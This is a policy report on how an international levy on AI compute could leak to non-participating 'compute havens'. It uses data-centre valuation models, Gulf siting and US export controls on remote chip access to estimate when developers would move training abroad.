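# AI levies and training outside participating states: compute havens, border charges and chip conditions

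## What an AI levy would charge and how training could escape it

An AI levy is a compulsory charge on the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence, on the use of AI, or on the revenue companies earn from it. Most current proposals are national taxes, and most would spend the money on workers who lose their jobs. Several states could also agree to collect a levy together and use it to fund international oversight by inspectors and testing laboratories, with an agency to run them. The agreement would not apply outside these participating states, so a developer of AI models could do the most expensive part of its work in a country that stayed out.

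A compute haven is a non-participating jurisdiction with enough AI chips, and enough power to run them, for developers to train there and avoid the levy. How much havens would reduce the levy's revenue depends on the cost of moving and on how participating states respond. Those states could impose a charge on imported AI services, attach conditions to the chips they export, or close their markets to developers who have not paid the levy.

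### Training, inference and what can move

Training is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Both need specialised chips, so a charge on chips or on their electricity falls on both unless the law separates them (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

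The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training a model produces a file of its parameters. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A second copy costs almost nothing. The chips used for training stay where they are, in a building with its own power supply. A developer could therefore train in a haven, send the file to a data centre in Frankfurt and serve European customers from there. Under a levy on training alone, it would owe nothing.

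A developer can move training abroad without moving any chips across a border, by renting or building capacity there for its next run and giving the old data centre other work. This still costs far more than sending a file, so a small levy may not be worth avoiding.

### Three things a levy could charge

A levy on compute at the data centre is charged where the chips are, which makes it an origin-based tax, one due where something is produced. The most detailed example is the *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), from the Democratic staff of the US Senate's tax-writing Finance Committee, who work for Senator Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat. It would charge operators of data centres in the United States a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts.

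A tax on receipts would miss training that a company does for its own model on its own chips, because no customer pays for it. The staff's answer is a deemed minimum. The tax office would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit markup, and tax the total if it exceeded actual receipts. The rule might apply to operators with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, and to any data centre where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services takes more than half the capacity.

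To escape a charge of this kind, a developer only has to move the computation; its head office, staff and customers can stay. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on electricity or water to tempt AI companies to "shop" for the lowest rates, including offshore. The Senate staff call foreign data centres that serve American customers an issue for further consideration, and suggest that America's lead in infrastructure and various non-tax barriers may deter some moves abroad. They are firmer about data centres in orbit, whose services to American customers would be taxable, with a withholding tax on the payments if the owner claims to be foreign. There is no obvious reason Congress could not tax a data centre in Canada the same way.

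**Tokens or services sold.** AI providers bill by the token, a word or a piece of one. A token tax is a surcharge on tokens, collected at the sale. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, likes taxing tokens because the companies already count them. He would also measure the underlying compute to stop companies from gaming the count.

The levy falls due when a sale is made, but the law must also define where the sale takes place. If it takes place where the seller is, the developer can escape the levy by moving its sales business outside the participating states. If it takes place where the customer is, moving the data centre makes no difference, and the developer can escape the levy only by giving up its customers in those states.

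A developer that trains a very capable model and keeps it for internal use sells no tokens, so it would pay no token tax. This gap matters for a levy meant to fund oversight. Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines, with no provider to bill them. Under the bill that Rep. Greg Casar introduced in August 2026, a company that deploys such a model would pay if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

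**Company revenue.** A state can also tax a share of an AI company's revenue. Profit is a more familiar tax base, but Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The revenue tax can apply either in the country where the company is resident and books its sales, or in the countries where its customers are. To escape the first version, the developer has to move its headquarters, or perhaps only the subsidiary that signs the contracts, and the training can stay where it is. Under the second, it faces the same choice as under a token tax that follows the customer.

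### Proposals as of late 2026

No international AI levy appears to be in force. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) described governments as eager to tax AI but unsure what exactly to tax. The body that an international levy would pay for does not exist either. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced models, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Guterres also proposed a $3 billion UN fund in February, but it is for computing power and skills in developing countries, and Anews'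 *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) mentions no compulsory charge to finance it.

The proposals with a rate attached are nearly all national:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model should go to the government, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).
- Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would add a 10% surcharge to token charges, about what American employers pay in payroll tax. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, wants the money in a lockbox for displaced workers.
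- Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), went to committee in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. Companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and both rates would rise once unemployment passes 5%, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
- Senator Bernie Sanders would take a one-time 50% tax from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in those companies through shares.
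- Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, wants a levy for the cultural sector on every commercial provider that markets or operates models in Europe, foreign ones included, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators* puts the rate at 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue from model sales there.

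Wyden's data-centre tax is now a discussion draft, and Wyden takes over the committee in 2027. The law firm Akin thinks parts of the draft could pass, especially the removal of existing tax breaks (*Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026).

Two proposals are international by design. *Taxing times*, a paper by the Oxford professor Ben Ansell for the British think tank IPPR, includes a token tax that "would likely rely on international cooperation" because it would require continuous audits of AI companies. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the existing global minimum tax on company profits and charging the most profitable firms more.

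None of these would pay for international oversight, though the academics Faivre and Cen list funding regulators as one of three good reasons to tax AI.

### Two routes of leakage

Leakage is the part of the charged activity that moves to, or grows in, non-participating states because of the levy. Suppose two developers, Alder inside the participating states and Birch outside them, compete for the same customers and each use $1 billion of compute a year. If the participating states put a 5% levy on compute at the data centre, Alder owes $50 million a year and Birch owes nothing.

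Alder may respond by moving a training run that uses $400 million of compute to Birch's country. Compute in the participating states then falls to $600 million, compute elsewhere rises to $1,400 million, and the levy raises $30 million. The rise elsewhere offsets the whole fall in the participating states, so leakage is 100% and the world total is unchanged.

Alder could instead stay where it is and raise its prices to cover the levy. Some customers would switch to Birch, which would need more compute to serve them, and others would buy less. Suppose Alder's compute falls by $100 million to $900 million, and Birch's rises by $80 million to $1,080 million. The levy collects $45 million. Leakage is 80%, because $80 million of the $100 million lost inside the participating states moves outside them. The other $20 million is a real reduction.

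In the second story no developer moved anything, so someone who watched only for data centres going abroad would conclude that the levy was working. Critics of token taxes mostly have this route in mind. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports the commentator Dave Friedman's argument that a tax on domestic providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign inference, and a similar complaint from the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey that such a tax makes foreign models more attractive.

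The two routes need different remedies. To stop the first, participating states have to make Alder pay wherever it trains, and they have some power over Alder because its offices and staff are on their territory. To stop the second, they have to collect from Birch, which may have only customers there.

### Charging where the customer is

Value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that about 170 countries have, deals with this problem. If a country charges 10% VAT on books, a home publisher sells a $20 book for $22 and passes $2 to the state. A reader who orders the same book from abroad also pays the $2, through the seller or at customs, so printing the book in another country saves no tax. When the home publisher sells abroad, the state refunds the VAT that the publisher paid on paper and printing, and the foreign reader pays whatever VAT applies there. If the country instead charged $2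 for every book printed within its borders, a publisher who printed abroad could sell the book for $20, and publishers would have a reason to move their presses.

VAT is destination-based, meaning it is due where the customer is, regardless of where the seller or factory is. The charge on printing presses is origin-based, like a levy on compute at the data centre. States can bring an origin-based charge closer to VAT with a border adjustment, which is a charge on imports equal to what domestic producers pay. A full border adjustment also includes an export rebate, which refunds the charge on goods or services sold abroad.

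With a border adjustment in place, Birch would pay a charge on what it sells into the participating states, and so would Alder on models it trained in a haven. In a third country, however, Alder's price would still include the levy and Birch's would not. An export rebate would remove that difference, but it would weaken the levy's purpose, because a developer that sold mostly abroad would get most of its money back and contribute little to oversight, however large its training runs.

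An invoice for an imported AI service shows the price of the tokens but not the compute behind them. To charge for that compute, an authority would need a figure for embedded compute, the training compute attributed to each unit of the service, much like the emissions embedded in a tonne of steel. If a developer trained a model with 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP and sold 10^15 tokens over its lifetime, each token would account for about 8.6 × 10^10 FLOP of training. But nobody knows the total number of tokens until the model is retired, and a foreign developer may decline to reveal how much compute it used. When a producer supplies no verified data, authorities can apply a default value. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges for the emissions embedded in certain imported goods, already uses default values.

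A destination-based charge on sales, such as Mensch's proposed levy, avoids that arithmetic. UN negotiators have a draft protocol that would let countries tax technology companies, including on cloud computing, according to where their users are (Bloomberg Law, *UN Draft Treaty Would Expand Nations' Rights to Tax Tech Giants*, 2026). Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy supports a similar approach for a country that imports its AI. In the simulation, corporate, compute and token taxes largely miss the licence fees that flow to foreign owners, and only a digital services tax or a withholding tax on the payments reaches them. Wossnig presents this result as conditional on the model's assumptions.

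Charging the levy on the customer's side creates a new disadvantage for domestic firms that use AI. Ansell's paper, as quoted by The National, warns that if Britain alone taxed tokens, British service firms that rely on AI would "pay taxes not faced by rival firms abroad". VAT avoids this problem by letting businesses reclaim the tax they pay on inputs, so that the final consumer bears it. According to Wossnig, the Brookings Institution leans towards the same solution for AI, with a levy inside VAT that exempts sales between businesses. That would protect the British firms, but the corporate use of AI that Casar and Weinberg set out to tax would then face no special charge.

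## Would a levy move a data centre? A 100-megawatt example

A levy on compute at the data centre gives a developer a reason to move, but moving also has a cost. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that cost for an AI levy, though a recent financial model supplies most of the numbers. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) valued the same AI data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and calculated how much value it loses when the project runs late, power gets more expensive or taxes rise.

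### The Carnegie model

The example is a hypothetical 100-megawatt (MW) data centre on a new site. One of the big cloud companies owns it and pays for it out of its own cash. It holds Nvidia's GB200 chips, the most common choice for very large projects in 2026.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues added up the owner's spending on chips, buildings, cooling, electricity, maintenance and staff, and applied each country's tax rules. They estimated revenue from published rental prices, assuming that the chips are busy 70% of the time and that prices fall each year as newer chips come out. A new facility at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month. In the model, the owner replaces the chips every four years and runs the site for twelve, after which the model adds a final value of eight times average yearly operating profit. Future money is discounted by about 6% a year after inflation. The total,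 which they call life-cycle value, is about $10 billion for a site in the United States.

The ten countries are Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. Revenue is assumed to be the same in all ten, so the ranking depends on costs, taxes and, above all, time. Getting from approval to the first running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures are judgements based on a limited number of projects. The team had start dates for twenty sites in the United States, but for a grid-connected site in India it relied mainly on two, in Mumbai and Chennai.

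The facility is worth most in the UAE, 3.5% more than in the United States, which ranks second. Germany ranks last. The ranking closely follows building time, because a year's delay costs the American site about $550 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference, since chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost and cost much the same everywhere. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the United States.

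### The break-even rate

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled higher revenue but not a levy. In their model, a 5% rise in revenue raises the value of the data centre by about 8.5%. Value rises by a larger percentage than revenue because costs stay the same, so nearly all the extra revenue is profit.

Each 1% of levy on compute revenue that the operator cannot pass on removes about 1.7% of the value (8.5 ÷ 5), or $170 million out of $10 billion. A 3% levy costs about $510 million. A levy of about 2% costs about $350 million, which equals the UAE's whole advantage over the United States.

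These levy figures are extrapolated from Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue result and do not appear in their paper. They assume the facility's value falls with revenue as fast as it rises, and that the operator can deduct the levy from its taxable profit. They also depend on margins. If chip rents were 20% lower, the facility would be worth about $6.6 billion, and a 1% levy would remove 2.1% of that instead of 1.7%. The researchers warn that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates.

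With the same multiplier, each setback in the model has an equivalent levy rate:

| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value | Levy with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million | 3.2% |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 2.6% |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million | 2.0% |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.0% |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million | 1.0% |
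| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million | 0.4% |
| 5% tariff on servers, same share borne by buyers | $43 million | 0.25% |

The tax that the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff proposed, a low single-digit percentage of receipts, falls in the upper half of this table. A developer should move when the levy it saves exceeds the cost of moving:

levy rate × 1.7 × value at home > cost of moving

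The model estimates the loss from moving to a worse site, but it leaves out other drawbacks of moving, such as political risk, security and the difficulty of hiring engineers in a new place. Finland, Canada and India rank below the United States but overtake it when American projects run a year late, so their values must be within about 5.5% of the American value. An American levy of a little over 3% would have the same effect as the delay.

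In the model, a site in Abu Dhabi is worth $350 million more than one in Texas before any levy, and a 2% American levy would double that lead. Yet most companies build in the United States. For most projects, then, either something outside the model must outweigh the $350 million, or the UAE cannot build enough data centres. I would therefore not treat 2% as the rate at which data centres start to leave. A 2% levy equals the largest location advantage in the model, which is already a lot for a company to ignore.

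### Pass-through, size and very low rates

The operator pays $170 million only if it absorbs the whole levy. If it can pass half on to its customers, a 1% levy costs it $85 million, and the rate that matches the UAE's advantage rises to about 4%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Amazon and Google charge for an older generation of Nvidia chips in different countries. Most prices were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. Customers who accept such price differences to have a server nearby, or to comply with a data-protection law, would probably accept a 1% surcharge.

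Those prices are for inference, however. A developer renting compute for training can choose the cheapest provider anywhere, so an operator selling training compute would have to absorb most of the levy. A developer that trains on its own chips can recover the levy only through the price of the finished model, in competition with rivals that paid no levy. A chip shortage does not help the operator much, because when every chip is rented out it is already charging as much as customers will pay, and the levy comes out of its profit.

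The example is also small by current standards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 MW as large but no longer enough for training the most advanced models. According to *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, the record for computing power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If value grows in proportion to size, a 1,000 MW site is worth about $100 billion and a 1% levy costs it $1.7 billion. Some costs of moving, such as negotiating with a foreign government or setting up a subsidiary there, hardly grow with size, so a bigger site has more reason to move. But it also has fewer places to go, because few countries can supply a gigawatt to one customer.

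A levy that only has to pay for oversight could be far below 1%. At 0.1%, the Carnegie facility would lose about $17 million over its life, roughly the cost of eleven days' delay, and a company seems unlikely to choose a different country over that. Epoch AI has tracked 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, roughly two hundred times the size of the example. If they all earned as much per megawatt as the Carnegie facility does when new, a 0.1% levy would raise nearly $500 million a year. Many of them hold older chips that earn less, and some would be in countries that had not joined, but even a fifth of that sum would pay for many inspectors. Taxes meant to replace lost wages need much higher rates, and at those rates relocation is a real problem.

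### Speed, power and tax breaks

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) also finds that getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. It compares ways to power a site of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 131 MW, across the continental United States. Connecting to the grid usually gives the cheapest electricity but takes between two and a half and five years, depending on the state. Solar panels with batteries take about two years but cost far more per unit of power.

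The team then counted every hour a chip waited for power as a loss of $2.40, the market rent. On that basis, the most efficient solar design was the cheapest option in 85% of locations. If gas plants took three years to arrive instead of four, the share fell to 55%.

Newkirk and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a lost year is about three times Carnegie's. A hundred thousand chips at $2.40 an hour each earn $2.1 billion in a year, or $1.6 billion per 100 MW, compared with $550 million in the Carnegie model. The estimates differ mostly because Newkirk and colleagues assume the owner has already bought the chips and could be renting them out elsewhere, whereas in the Carnegie model a late project also buys its chips late.

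If the higher figure is right, avoiding a levy justifies only a very short delay. Ignoring discounting and falling rents, a 1% levy over twelve years costs about six weeks of revenue, and a 3% levy about four months. The study covers one country and doesn't address taxes on compute, so it supports the Carnegie result only on the value of time.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, give taxes a larger role. They used language models to analyse company reports, policy documents and news coverage, and concluded that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and tax incentives favour them, while Google and Meta follow renewable power and good network connections. Their method relies on what people write about sites, and politicians and companies like to write about tax breaks, so it may overstate how much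 the breaks matter.

Still, a large enough tax break can compete with speed in the choice of a site. India offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars. Avoiding a 3% levy would save the site about as much, and a haven could offer both savings.

### Moving one training run

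In the short run, a developer can avoid the time it takes to build abroad by renting chips already installed there. Suppose Alder, the developer inside the participating states in the earlier example, has a training run that uses $400 million of compute over 100 days. A 1% levy costs it $4 million, or one day of compute. If moving the run wastes two days, or if the foreign chips cost 2% more to rent, moving costs $8 million and Alder should stay. A 5% levy costs $20 million, so a smooth move would save money.

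Distance is not a major obstacle to using a data centre. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to data centres abroad will provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, with about three-quarters of that in Southeast Asia. The institute expects the share to reach 31% by the end of 2027. But a levy of a few percent would give companies a much weaker reason to go abroad than American export rules gave Chinese companies, which could not legally buy the best chips at home.

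The harder problem is finding enough free chips. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries combined have about 18%. If the United States joined the levy, moving the work of a quarter of its compute would fill that 18%, even if every chip there were idle and no other country had joined. If the United States stayed out, most of the world's compute would already be beyond the levy and hardly anyone would need to move.

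Few countries in the remaining 18% have a single site big enough for the largest training runs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. They found no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but people in the industry estimate that half of it serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In November the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

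National shares can also mislead because many of the largest machines are open to remote customers, so a machine's location does not show who uses it, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Ownership is more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies would therefore make most of the decisions about moving, and they all do business in the countries most likely to join a levy.

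### Siting the next cluster

Limits on foreign capacity loosen over several years. A company will not abandon a finished data centre and its grid connection over a levy, but it replaces the chips every few years and can install the next set elsewhere. The largest sites also grow so quickly that new capacity soon exceeds existing capacity.

Countries can become hosts quickly. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, listed the locations where six big cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. The UAE had three cloud locations, none with AI chips, and Malaysia had one, which offered a chip from 2017. The count left out private clusters, but the change since then is obvious. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the total for gigawatt-scale plans in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil at almost 24 gigawatts. It still projects that countries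 outside the United States, China and Europe will hold only about 11% of the world's compute at the end of the decade.

The shortage of power is already a reason to build abroad. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modelled where data centres would go if companies sited them for power, water, land and network connections and sent the work there by fibre-optic cable. The preferred locations were Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. In the model, more than 95% of the capacity that would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection in 2030 could come online. Real companies will not closely follow a global plan produced by an optimiser, but the result suggests that a levy could push some projects abroad that already have reason to go.

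Whether a data centre could escape the levy by moving depends on which states join. Finland and Norway are among the countries asking for an international agency to oversee advanced AI, so a data centre that moved to either might still have to pay.

### The Gulf as a haven

The UAE is the obvious candidate on the Carnegie figures. The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts are due this year and everything beyond the first phase is only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a developer there can avoid the years-long wait for a grid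 connection that American projects may face.

Power is still a constraint. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centres do now, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. The country is building solar, battery and gas plants to meet the demand.

The Carnegie baseline leaves out the war with Iran. The National reports that Iran hit two Amazon sites in the UAE in March 2026 and that its military threatened Stargate in a video the next month. By September the Emirati government was reportedly replacing the single large campus with a network of smaller sites that would have air defences and some underground facilities. The network would be harder to destroy but worse for training, which works best when the chips are close together.

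Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, building costs rise by 10% and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. The UAE's value falls to 1.7% below the American one, and an American levy of about 1% would make the two equal. In the longer war, with a year's delay, 20% higher building costs and insurance at 1%, the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. An American levy of about 4.6% would close that gap.

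Even the longer-war scenario may understate the cost of insurance. The same paper cites an estimate that, after the fighting began, war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Insuring the whole site at that price would cost about five times what the scenario allows.

Work on the first phase has continued regardless. In August, an executive of Khazna, the data-centre company involved, said that two 100 MW buildings had been enclosed within about a year of the project's announcement and that the war had not delayed deliveries (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Khazna has an interest in reassuring its customers, but El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* also described the first 200 MW as almost finished in October. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the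 Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks it is misguided to treat the strikes as the end of the region's ambitions.

Nearly three months into the war, The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that companies were pausing decisions on new AI investment in the Gulf. A levy would affect those decisions rather than projects under way, which have already chosen their sites. A developer that chose the Gulf would also need American chips, and the US government controls where those can go.

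## US export rules on AI chips and the training that moved abroad

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese developers that could no longer buy the best chips started renting them in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, and in November 2026 the United States extended its controls to chip rentals. This episode is the closest there has been to a trial of an AI levy with a compute haven nearby, because companies moved a great deal of computation abroad in response to a government rule, and the government then tried to regulate that computation by controlling the chips.

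### Chinese developers in rented data centres

A US rule of October 2023 barred sellers from exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not mention renting time on someone else's chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, customers had signed up for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023. By August 2026 they had signed up for more than 2.3 gigawatts, some of it in buildings still under construction.

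People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many developers had compromised by training their models abroad and running them at home. Training needs the best chips, while inference can run on the weaker ones available in China (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). A developer avoiding a levy on training would divide its work the same way.

The evidence on particular developers varies in quality. In July 2026, during a trade dispute, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that came close to the best American ones in several tests. In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models on Nvidia's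 Blackwell chips, which include the GB300 (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The US bars those chips from China, so the companies must have rented or smuggled them, but DePue's finding does not show which.

Leases and company accounts provide firmer evidence. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba also sought US permission to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US government returned the applications without a decision.

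In ChinaTalk's model, compute rented abroad makes up about a fifth of all the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power). In April, ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third of the total, so these figures could still change a lot. The Institute for Progress estimates a slightly higher share, 24%, and expects rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Smugglers also brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

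So training can move abroad on a scale of a million chips, and in this case it took about three years. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An authority looking for leakage from a levy might likewise have only a handful of large sites to watch, at least in the early years.

About four-fifths of Chinese compute stayed in China even though the best chips were available only abroad. That share overstates how reluctant companies were to move, because it includes chips they bought before the rules tightened and chips that Chinese firms make. Still, a ban on buying the best hardware shifted only a minority of the compute in three or four years, so a 1% levy should shift much less.

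### Was the renting legal?

For most of this period, companies had good reason to think that US export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the agency thought it lacked that power. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could not freely buy the chips, as Liu (2026) points out in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, but they could rent access to them.

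BIS now reads the 2023 words "for an entity" as having covered any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute, and it has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Before the new rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told data-centre customers to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

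*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a seller to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that the site will give "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s or four racks of GB300s.

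The threshold of 12 million TPP is low. At 16 bits, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP over 100 days at full speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about fifteen times as many chips for the same period.

The rule requires the seller to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese tenants. An operator that later starts serving such tenants must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

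The rule has two large exceptions. Compute used only to recommend products or content needs no licence. ByteDance's main business depends on recommendations, so how much of its compute is exempt depends heavily on how strictly BIS reads "only". The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, since a chip that stays there is not an export. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that a rule blocking only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead.

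The rule affected behaviour even before it took effect. On 12 November, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity while they could. Governments should similarly expect developers to bring forward their largest runs between the announcement of a levy and its first payment date. After the rule came out, banks held up four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) attributes lenders' exposure to the boom's dependence on Chinese tenants, whereas American cloud companies pay for much of their own construction. A haven that attracted developers mainly because it had no levy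 would be open to the same kind of shock.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration had tried something far broader. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, would have regulated where AI chips could go in every country in the world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, goes through it in detail. The framework sorted countries into three tiers:

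| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and chip-making countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | No cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE, Switzerland and Poland | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargo | Near-automatic refusal |

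The tier 2 cap was a total for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027. The cap measured computing power, so more powerful chips would have used it up faster. About 13,000 GB300s have the same computing power as 50,000 H100s. Buyers could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents outside the cap if they notified BIS. A tier 2 company that passed a security review could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. However, CSIS notes that applicants had to show they were cutting supply ties with China, which could mean replacing Chinese networking equipment.

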